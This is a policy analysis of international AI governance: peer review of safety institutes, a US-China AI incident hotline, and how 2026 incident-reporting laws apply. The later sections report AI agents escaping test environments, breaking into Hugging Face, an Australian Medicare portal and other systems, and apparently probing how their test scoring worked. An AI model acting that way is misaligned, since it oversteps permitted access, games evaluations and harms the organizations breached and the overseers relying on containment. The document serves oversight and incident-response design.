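The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on rules for banks, does a similar job but has a secretariat. The secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel and is made up largely of supervisors on loan from the members. The committee's standards are not legally binding either.

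Since 2012 the Basel Committee has assessed whether its members' rules match the agreed text. A team of experts from other members compares the two, visits the jurisdiction and gives one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. The secretariat supports the team, and the Committee publishes the report. Members often correct their rules during the assessment to avoid having faults published.

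The experts still come from other members, so this is still peer review, and the staff mainly make it more consistent. People who have worked on the last five assessments can tell a new team how earlier teams treated the same deviation. WENRA had to make every country redo its marks when the reviewers' standards changed. Basel teams also collect figures from banks to judge how much a deviation affects the capital the banks hold. This addresses the weakness of WENRA's C mark, which could mean that either one word or a whole rule was missing.

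Competent staff can make a member's departure from the standards public, but they can't enforce the standards, so a government willing to put up with the embarrassment can keep its rule. In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because EU law exempted banks from a capital charge on derivatives trades with many non-financial companies. The EU has kept an exemption of this kind ever since.

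### Outside scores for the G7 and G20

The G7 and G20 have no peer review of this kind for their promises as a whole. Instead, outside researchers at the University of Toronto score members' compliance, and students do much of the work. They choose a sample of priority commitments from each summit and look for evidence of what each member did to meet them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The researchers average the scores and convert the result to a percentage by adding one and dividing by two.

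Over the years, average compliance has been roughly 70 percent for the G20 and about 75 percent for the G7. These figures overstate how often members fully keep their promises, because partial compliance counts as 50 percent. If five of ten members keep a promise fully, four keep it partly and one does nothing, the average is 70 percent, although half the members fell short.

The usual objection is that easy promises raise the score. Suppose governments make ten promises at a summit. Six are already government policy and score 95 percent, and four are difficult and score 35 percent, so the average is 71 percent. If governments replace two of the difficult promises with easy ones at the next summit, the average rises to 83 percent without any change in how they behave. Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring easy and hard promises separately, but then they have to judge which are which.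 The scores also can't show whether a government acted because of the summit or would have done so anyway.

A clear advantage of outside scoring is that it doesn't require the members' permission. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) applied this approach to AI, using public information to assess how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, on 22 indicators. Most did relatively well on having institutions and less well on technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

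The Conference is based in China, and several Chinese AI companies contributed, but the project also had a co-lead from the University of Cambridge. The project team warns against reading the results as a ranking. A bigger limitation is that public information shows whether a country has an arrangement on paper but provides little evidence of whether anyone uses it, which someone would need inside access to check.

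### What companies report under the Hiroshima Process

In October 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies all answer the same questionnaire, which covers topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

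Twenty organizations reported in the first round in spring 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several large Japanese companies and some small firms that do not train frontier models. No Chinese developer took part. Reporting is voluntary, so the companies that most need to report may be missing.

The framework does not provide for outside audits. A company can praise its testing program without having to produce the test results, and no reviewer asks for them. Most of the questions are also open-ended, so one company may answer a question about risk with a detailed procedure and another with a paragraph of principles, and both answers count as responses.

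The framework has two of the five steps, self-assessment and publication. It lacks an examination, a deadline for corrections, and standards precise enough that anyone can judge whether a company meets them. It still has some value, because a company that publishes a false account of its safety practices may have to answer for it to customers, journalists or a court. The common questionnaire also shows readers which subjects a company avoids.

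The easiest improvement would be written questions like those WENRA's members send one another. OECD staff or a few AI safety institutes could pick five answers from each company, ask for the evidence and publish the exchange. Competitors are poorly suited to this because each has trade secrets to protect and an interest in making the others look careless. Some governments now legally require developers to report incidents, but a report of one incident does not show whether the company's other answers are true.

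### A design for reviewing an AI safety institute

AI safety institutes could start by reviewing one another. Suppose institutes B and C review institute A, which ran 12 evaluations of AI models in the past year. The five items below turn general advice, like that in the NAAIMES best-practice document, into statements that reviewers can mark. The details, such as the number of transcripts, are illustrative.

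| Item | What B and C need to see | What secrecy may keep from them |
|---|---|---|
| A wrote down what it was testing for before the first run | The dated plan | Details of a threat, such as a route to a biological weapon |
| A kept the final questions apart from those it used for tuning | Both sets of questions and a log of who opened them | Questions that would help someone do harm |
| A recorded the wording, settings and model version | The record, and a repeat of one test from it | Access to a model that its developer has not released |
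| Staff read at least 50 transcripts for errors | A sample of transcripts with the readers' notes | Working instructions for a cyberattack |
| A reported a margin of error with the main result | The report and the calculation | Reports that went only to A's government |

B and C should choose which evaluations to examine, because A would offer its best ones. Suppose A looked at the final questions too early in three of its 12 evaluations. If B and C pick four at random, the probability that they miss all three is 126/495, or about 25 percent. If they pick six, it falls to 84/924, or about 9 percent. They should therefore pick six if they have time.

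Four of the items are secret mainly because of what the documents contain, but the reviewers can sometimes check an item without seeing the contents. Before tuning begins, A could send B a digital fingerprint of the file of final questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. B could later confirm, without reading the questions, that A had used the same ones. The fingerprint would not prove that nobody at A had looked at the questions early, so B and C would also need the access log, and they would have to trust it. They could read the more sensitive transcripts at A's office without taking copies.

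Repeating a test on an unreleased model is harder, because A's agreement with the developer may bar it from giving anyone else access. The reviewers could instead repeat one of A's tests on a model with published weights. This would show whether A keeps good records in general, though A may be more careful with work it knows others can repeat. Institutes could avoid part of the problem by writing a right of review into future agreements with developers, if the developers accept it.

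The reviewers could use WENRA's three marks and add a fourth, "not shown", for anything they cannot check because it is secret. Giving a C in those cases would punish an institute for keeping a promise of confidentiality to a developer, while giving an A would let any institute pass by classifying its files. The published report should list how many of each mark the member received, so that a member with many items "not shown" would at least have to explain itself to the others.

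If two institutes each assign two people for ten days to review A, and A spends 15 person-days answering them, the review takes 55 person-days. Reviewing each of ten members every two years would take 275 person-days a year, adding about a third to the 860 days that members spend in the illustrative network described earlier. Members could manage this, but the extra work would be noticeable for an institute with two engineers.

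The review should take about three months. WENRA's second review took almost 29 months from the date of the self-assessments to the final report, and by then several countries had changed their rules. A could have six months to correct each gap, and B and C would then check only those items. In the next round, two different institutes should review A, and A should not review either of them in the same year. Otherwise two members could easily agree to be lenient with each other.

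## Warning other governments and reviewing incidents together

Two institutes can take three months to review a third because nothing urgent depends on the result. When an AI system causes serious harm, or nearly does, the government that finds out first can't wait that long to warn any others in danger. Afterwards, they all need to learn why it happened.

One government warns another that something is wrong now so that the other can protect itself and doesn't mistake an accident for an attack. The warning may be two lines long and partly wrong, but it is useless if it arrives a week late, so each government needs someone on duty at all hours. Covering the 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year mentioned earlier takes about five full-time officials per government, if each works 220 days. An incident review takes logs, engineers and several weeks of work, and it can wait for the next scheduled meeting.

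A warning also requires a government to admit less than a review does. The government only has to report that something has gone wrong, whereas in a review it has to explain why, perhaps while victims are suing the developer. If officials think a warning will count as an admission of fault, they will wait for legal advice before sending one, so the rules should state that it does not.

### The American and Soviet navies

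In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and crews sometimes aimed guns at the other side or steered as if to ram. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It is binding but has no secretariat.

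Under the agreement, crews may not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, shine searchlights at a ship's bridge, or drop objects from aircraft near a ship. A ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision, though the agreement sets no fixed distance. Each side gives three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping.

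After a collision or a near miss, each navy sends its account through the other country's naval attaché, an officer posted to the embassy in the sender's capital. Once a year, delegations led by admirals meet to review the accounts and discuss what their captains should do differently. Naval officers do nearly all of this, with little publicity. Sending accounts through attachés is fairly slow, so the arrangement is mostly used for review. Ships can signal each other directly when a message is urgent.

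According to commonly quoted American figures, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year after the agreement. These figures are rough because they depend on what American crews reported and what their navy considered serious.

Other things were also changing at the time. The two governments signed the agreement at the same summit as their first treaties limiting nuclear weapons, and relations were improving generally. Soviet captains were gaining experience far from home, and admirals on both sides had their own reasons to stop losing ships and aircraft to dangerous maneuvers. But the Soviet navy was also spending more time at sea in the 1970s, which should have led to more incidents.

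The record of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement in tense years is better evidence of its effect. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, well over a hundred American and Soviet ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and the American commander reported that the Soviet ships had mostly respected the agreement. The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, although the two sides delayed the 1985 meeting after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. The agreement probably reduced incidents, but nobody can say by how much.

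The agreement also covered only the high seas and did not settle the hardest political question, which was where ships had a right to sail. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

Both navies could bring photographs and radar records of a near miss to the meeting, because both crews had seen it. Governments reviewing an AI incident would lack this advantage. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer, the victim sees part of what it did, but the developer has the logs needed to work out why. Officials can therefore compare two accounts of the incident only if one government is willing to hand over evidence that the other can't check.

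### The American and Chinese militaries

The United States and China signed their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up yearly meetings and working groups on safety at sea but, unlike the Soviet agreement, did not list banned behavior. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. When officials met under the agreement that September, they had no shared rule for judging either pilot's actions, and they disagreed about whether the American plane should have been there. The two militaries added rules of behavior for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015.

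China canceled the talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. They resumed in Hawaii in April 2024. The US Defense Department counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. The increase began almost a year before the suspension, so the suspension didn't cause it. But the two militaries had no regular meeting to review these interceptions when they were most frequent.

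Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the two militaries held a working group meeting in Hawaii in May 2026 and a second in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, together with the annual meeting. In Shanghai they reviewed the past year's use of the rules of behavior and chose topics for 2027. A separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The account comes from the Chinese navy and doesn't give the number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews changed how either side flies or sails.

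### Confidential reports on medical devices

Besides writing guidance, members of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum exchange confidential reports about products that may be dangerous. If a regulator notices that a heart pump keeps failing, for example, it sends the other participating regulators a standard form describing the product, the manufacturer, the problem and what it has done so far. They can then look for the same failure in their own markets. A regulator has to accept the confidentiality rules and train its staff before taking part.

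Officials must use judgment in applying the criteria for sending a report. They consider how serious the harm is, whether it was unexpected, whether the patients are especially vulnerable, and whether other regulators could do anything useful about it. A report can concern a worrying pattern that has not yet led to a recall. Confidentiality matters most in these cases because the regulator may be wrong about the manufacturer.

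Regulators send each other a tiny fraction of the reports they receive. The American regulator alone gets over two million reports of device problems a year, more than anyone abroad could read. Being selective keeps the exchange manageable, but a regulator may not hear about a fault that a colleague abroad considered too minor to pass on.

This kind of exchange is slower than an emergency warning and faster than a full review. It would suit a fault that several developers' models may share, as long as nobody is in immediate danger. But the device regulators have an advantage over AI institutes, because they can usually compel a manufacturer to answer questions and because faults in devices such as heart pumps are seldom military secrets.

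### How the US-China AI channel came about

The first attempt was a meeting of officials in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after President Biden and President Xi had agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions, including limits on chip sales. The two sides set no date for a second round. In November 2024 the presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva group had not met again when Biden left office two months later.

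The talks seem to have stalled mainly because each side came to discuss a different subject. They also produced no small, regular task, such as reviewing a year's collisions, to give officials a reason to meet again.

The second attempt began within trade negotiations. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported on 21 September that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the United States and China had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline. They hoped to reach a common view of major risks such as runaway agents. Three days later, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), China's commerce ministry described this as the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations, which Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led.

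President Trump and President Xi then endorsed the plan in Washington. The table compares the Chinese wording, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, with the American wording, reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

| | Chinese foreign ministry | White House |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "China-US AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
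| Subject | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of SI |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |
| Next meeting | In November | By November |

The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept "AI". The Trump administration uses the two terms for the same thing, so the difference is mostly in wording. But a written threshold that used "superintelligence" could be read as excluding this year's incidents, because many researchers reserve the word for systems far more capable than any human, and none of the incidents involved one. A threshold that describes events, such as an agent entering a computer without permission, would avoid this ambiguity.

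### What happened in November

In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave the fullest Chinese description of what the November round should settle. A person involved on the Chinese side explained that China and the United States had left the specifics for November because time was short in September. They needed to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what should happen if one side didn't report. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a say.

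Bessent set out American expectations in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would qualify as an incident or how either side should respond to an alert. China's summary didn't mention pre-release testing.

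Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He announced "joint guardrails" the next day, back in Washington. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. The Chinese account was equally general. Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

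Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much involvement is enough. An oral understanding may influence the presidents' own decisions, but a duty officer can't apply it.

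It is unclear whether the promised round of the dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade consultations. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as due that month, which suggests that the presidents' meeting had not replaced it. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th. Even if officials met, they have announced no threshold, contact office or procedure.

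The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. Because trade officials lead the AI dialogue, it has senior people and a regular schedule, which the Geneva talks lacked. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now stop the AI talks too. It would be safer to run the incident channel from an office that doesn't handle trade.

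### What the channel still needs

The governments first have to agree on a notification threshold, the level of seriousness above which they must report. Experts who spoke to VOA differed on where it might fall. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more notifications, but it would also catch problems earlier, since an agent has to get into a hospital's computers before it can shut them down.

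Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The channel will work best for accidents, because a government that has ordered an attack won't report it. Crimes committed with AI fall in between, and police in the two countries could handle many of them.

Someone then has to decide whether an event meets the threshold. If the decision needs a minister's signature, the warning may be delayed over a weekend. A duty officer should be able to send a warning alone, under a rule that honest mistakes will not count against them. The receiving side also needs a way to make contact first, because the victim of an intrusion may notice it before the developer does. Either office should be able to ask "is this yours?" and expect an answer within a fixed time.

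The deadline depends on the slowest step. Suppose a developer takes six hours to notice that an agent has escaped, its government takes one hour to check the report, and the other government takes two hours to reach the hospital at risk. Cutting the check to 30 minutes would shorten the total by about 6 percent. The developer's delay matters far more, and domestic law may allow a long one. California, for example, gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Triolo therefore argues that both countries need domestic reporting systems before they can agree on a threshold.

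Triolo expects the channel to need some dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Five people per country is a lot for an institute, so it would be cheaper to use a government operations center that is already open all night and keep an engineer on call. The centers should communicate in writing. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters, which gave each side time to translate and think. Regular test messages would show whether the centers are still monitoring the channel.

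A short first message could state when the event began, which computers or network addresses it involves, what the system seems to be doing, whether it is still running, and that the sending government didn't order it. The message need not include the model's design or how the event was detected.

The receiving office should acknowledge the message within minutes and pass the useful parts to whoever can act on them. The sender should send an update within a day and a final message when the danger is over. The case would then go on the list for the next review meeting, because without a review each side would learn little from the warnings.

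### A sample threshold and three incidents

Suppose country A, the home of a developer, and country B agree on two tests. The first is whether an AI system acting outside its limits has affected computers or people in B, or could do so within 72 hours. The second is whether at least one of these is true:

- the developer can't confirm that it has stopped the system
- people could die, or an essential service could fail
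- B could reasonably mistake the event for an attack by A

If an event meets both tests, A warns B within an hour of learning of it. If it meets only the first, A sends a confidential written report within 14 days, much as the device regulators do. Otherwise A need not report it. Both deadlines are illustrative.

| Invented incident | First test | Second test | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes from a closed test environment and copies public pages from a shopping site in B. Staff stop it after 20 minutes. | Met | Not met | Sends a written report within 14 days |
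| An agent steals passwords from a hospital group in B. The developer has stopped one copy of it but can't find two others. | Met | Met: still running, and a danger to patients | Warns B within an hour |
| Agents disable part of an electricity grid in B while the two navies are in a standoff. | Met | Met on all three grounds | Warns B at once and wakes A's leaders |

If the site in the first case belonged to B's defense ministry, A should send a warning, because B might see the visit as spying even though the agent had done no more damage. The duty officer therefore has to find out who owns the computers before choosing the slower route.

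In the hospital case, the warning is worth sending even if the missing copies turn out not to exist. B can ask the hospital group to change its passwords, which would cause some inconvenience, and A can correct the warning the next day.

In the electricity case, B will almost certainly notice before A does. B's officials will want to know whether A's government is behind it, and A may not know enough to answer. Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as The Straits Times and EconoTimes report. He called a hotline a step in the right direction but argued that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. According to Sisson, both countries' leaders should be told quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. So the threshold should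 include a separate rule for when to wake a president, one that the duty officer can apply without deciding who is to blame.

### False alarms, spying and silence

A low threshold would produce many false alarms. Suppose developers in A report 200 events a year, of which four deserve a warning. If the duty officers recognize 95 percent of the serious events and wrongly pass on 5 percent of the others, they will send about 3.8 correct warnings and 9.8 false ones a year. More than 70 percent of the warnings would be false, even though the officers judge 95 percent of events correctly. B's officials might soon stop responding to warnings at night.

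If an engineer calls the developer as a second check before the message goes out, and this removes 80 percent of the false alarms and 5 percent of the correct warnings, about 3.6 correct warnings and 2 false ones remain each year. The call also causes some delay. Duty officers could also label messages as confirmed or unconfirmed. Even without this check, an office that is open all night can tolerate ten false alarms a year, provided that B's response to an unconfirmed message takes little effort, such as checking a few computers.

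Intelligence gathering is harder to deal with. A warning reveals something about what A's models can do and what A can detect, and B could ask follow-up questions mainly to learn more. A detailed description of a fault might help B attack the same model. Chan told EconoTimes that the two sides could start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Network addresses and times would meet that condition, and A could withhold the cause until the developer had fixed the fault. Waiting protects A but leaves B's developers exposed for longer if their models have the same fault.

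A government could also lie through the channel, for instance by blaming a deliberate intrusion on a runaway agent. B should therefore check A's assurance. It can see whether the intrusion stops when A promises that it will, and whether A's later account matches B's own logs. If A gives the same explanation three times in a year, it will not be very convincing.

Governments do not always answer each other's calls in a crisis. After the 2001 collision, American officials complained that their Chinese counterparts were not answering the phone. In February 2023, China declined a call from the American defense secretary shortly after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. By then the naval talks had been suspended for six months. Leaders may stay silent because they have not yet decided what to say, or because they think answering would look weak or embolden the other side.

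There are some reasons to expect an AI channel to do better. Triolo thinks it could remain useful when tension is high, although its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Both governments would want to know about an uncontrolled AI agent in their own hospitals, whatever they thought of each other. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting through several years of bad relations. The Shanghai meeting in November 2026 also went ahead in the week that new American chip restrictions took effect, though this was only a mild test because relations were fairly good at the time.

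The two governments can make an unanswered warning less likely by keeping the duty offices separate from the dialogue, so that canceling a meeting doesn't close the channel. They could also agree that an acknowledgment means only that the message has arrived, so that a duty officer can answer at once without waiting for a political decision. If no acknowledgment came within 15 minutes, the sender could try relaying the warning through an agreed third country, such as Singapore, and then warn the hospital or power company directly.

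## Getting incident evidence from developers and comparing it

A government must find out what happened in an incident before it can warn others or help to review it. Officials abroad see the developer's logs and test settings only if several people pass them on, and most of those people have some reason not to.

### From a developer's logs to another government

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into a computer in Australia. The table shows how evidence would get from the company's logs to Australian officials, and then to competitors whose models may have the same fault.

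| Step | Who can stop the information | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the intrusion in the logs | The company's test team, or an outside evaluator that ran the test | Nobody has time to read most logs, or the evaluator's contract forbids it to talk |
| The company tells its own government | Lawyers and executives | Lawsuits, trade secrets, fear of new restrictions |
| That government tells Australia | The agency that received the report, or the foreign ministry | Confidentiality rules, or a wish to keep the intelligence value |
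| Either government tells other developers | Both governments and the first company | The details could help an attacker before the company has fixed the fault |

Information can also travel without passing through everyone in the table. The owner of the Australian computer may notice the intrusion, the company may contact the owner directly, or an employee may go to the authorities.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why companies do too little to prepare for incidents together. Everyone benefits from preparation, but the cost falls on the company that slows down or pays for standby staff. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, which leaves them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. The same reasoning seems to apply to reporting, since a company that describes its own fault takes on legal risk while its competitors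 learn from the report without sharing that risk.

Developers may also worry about how their own government will react. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Even if the order was justified, it will probably make developers more reluctant to report similar faults voluntarily.

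### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers lost control of agents they were testing. The table gives the dates for three cases, with a dash where the date is unconfirmed.

| What happened | When | Developer identified it | Those affected knew | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from their own findings | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI's technical report on 26 August |
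| An OpenAI agent opened nonpublic files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | September, when Australia's prime minister confirmed it |
| Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organizations | From April | — | — | 30 July |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

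Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. In that time, Hugging Face had evidence of an intrusion and OpenAI had the logs that would explain it, but neither could compare the two. A victim needs a way to ask several developers at once whether the agent is theirs.

The Medicare case took much longer, with the Australian authorities hearing of it 84 days after the agent opened the files. The delay seems to have done little harm, because an Australian review found that the agent had not reached any sensitive personal data, but nobody in Australia could check this during those 84 days.

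The Hugging Face case also shows that a review can provide information that an early warning cannot. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, examine the evidence, and both published reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. The finding about scoring matters to any developer that uses automated scoring, and a two-line alert on 20 July could not have included it. However, OpenAI chose the reviewers, and both are American. Foreign governments had no equivalent right to see the logs.

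Meta and Google have also had incidents, both involving the same outside evaluator, Irregular. It is less clear whether Irregular was involved in Anthropic's incidents. Biometric Update attributes them to a configuration error that gave the models internet access, and does not name an evaluator. Irregular's involvement matters because an evaluator that works for several developers can repeat one mistake in all their tests. Such an evaluator is also well placed to notice the pattern and, if its contracts allow, to tell one client about another's problem.

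### What an early review could have changed

An early shared review would probably have helped most with faults in how a test was set up. If one company finds that its test machines can reach the internet when they shouldn't, its competitors can check their own machines in a day or so. If a shared evaluator made the mistake, correcting it once could protect all of its clients.

It is harder to say whether a review could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to contain them, so a reminder to check the internet settings might not have been enough. But if OpenAI had noticed the Medicare access at once and reviewed it within 15 days, the review would have been ready on 3 July, eight days before the attack began. OpenAI might then have tightened its controls or postponed the July test. This is speculative, since the two incidents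 may have had different causes.

Prompt reporting also doesn't help if nobody has noticed the incident. Anthropic's cases go back to April. If the company found them only by searching old logs in July, a three-day reporting deadline would not have produced a warning any sooner, but a requirement to check its logs every week might have. Incident reviewers should therefore find out how long the developer took to notice the incident, as well as how long it took to tell anyone.

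### What the reporting laws cover

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU AI Act's duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines that the Act leaves open.

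| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | The same four kinds | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other harm. |
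| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Who else may learn of it | State bodies and the federal government, but not the public through records requests | The public, through annual reports from 2028 | Foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU |

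New York's governor insisted on changes to the state's bill that brought it closer to California's law. The two laws define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*) and catastrophic risk in the same way (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Wikiwand's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the 24-hour rule and the annual reports. The laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines.

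California's 15-day reporting duty applies to every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue, so a small company with a very large model would have to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) instead describes the duty as one for large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so lawyers' summaries of these laws need to be read with some care.

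### Whether the 2026 incidents had to be reported

California's definition has four parts, and the first three require harm. The first covers unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The second covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The third covers loss of control that causes death or injury. None of the incidents in the table of dates is known to have hurt anyone or caused damage on that scale.

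That leaves the fourth part, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each condition in the Hugging Face case. The Anthropic cases look even less likely to qualify, because a configuration error gave the models their internet access. So California law quite possibly did not require a report of any of these cases.

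The same would be true in New York if the incidents happened again next year, because they would fall outside the definition and the shorter deadline would not apply.

The European rules are broader, since an agent's break-in could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, which would give the developer five days to report it. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, and all the incidents in the table happened during testing. A developer's duty to report them in Europe may therefore depend on whether the agent ran on a released model or an unreleased one. Meta also declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025, so the five-day limit does not bind it.

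These laws mostly cover incidents that cause harm, whereas the useful warning in 2026 came from agents getting into systems they should not have been in. Legislators had a reason to focus on harm, since a law that covered every escape would produce many reports of trivial events. But a body reviewing incidents across developers would have had nothing to review this year under California's threshold, so it would need a lower one.

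Every deadline set as a fixed number of days starts when the developer discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. If a developer discovers a break-in on 1 March that meets all the definitions, it must tell New York by 4 March, the EU by 6 March and California by 16 March. If it doesn't check its logs until May and only then discovers the break-in, the deadlines start in May, and it can still meet them. The date of discovery in the Medicare case is unconfirmed, so the 84 days alone don't show whether OpenAI would have met a deadline.

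California's law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, so a victim can file one without waiting for the developer. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so a victim's report could go unread. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. These summaries cover the stage at which the 2026 incidents occurred, but they need not describe particular events.

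### Passing a report abroad

Under SB 53, California's attorney general or emergency office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Foreign governments are not on the list. Before passing a report on, the officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027 the emergency office will also publish an anonymized annual summary. Foreign officials can read it, but it will come too late and in too little detail for a review.

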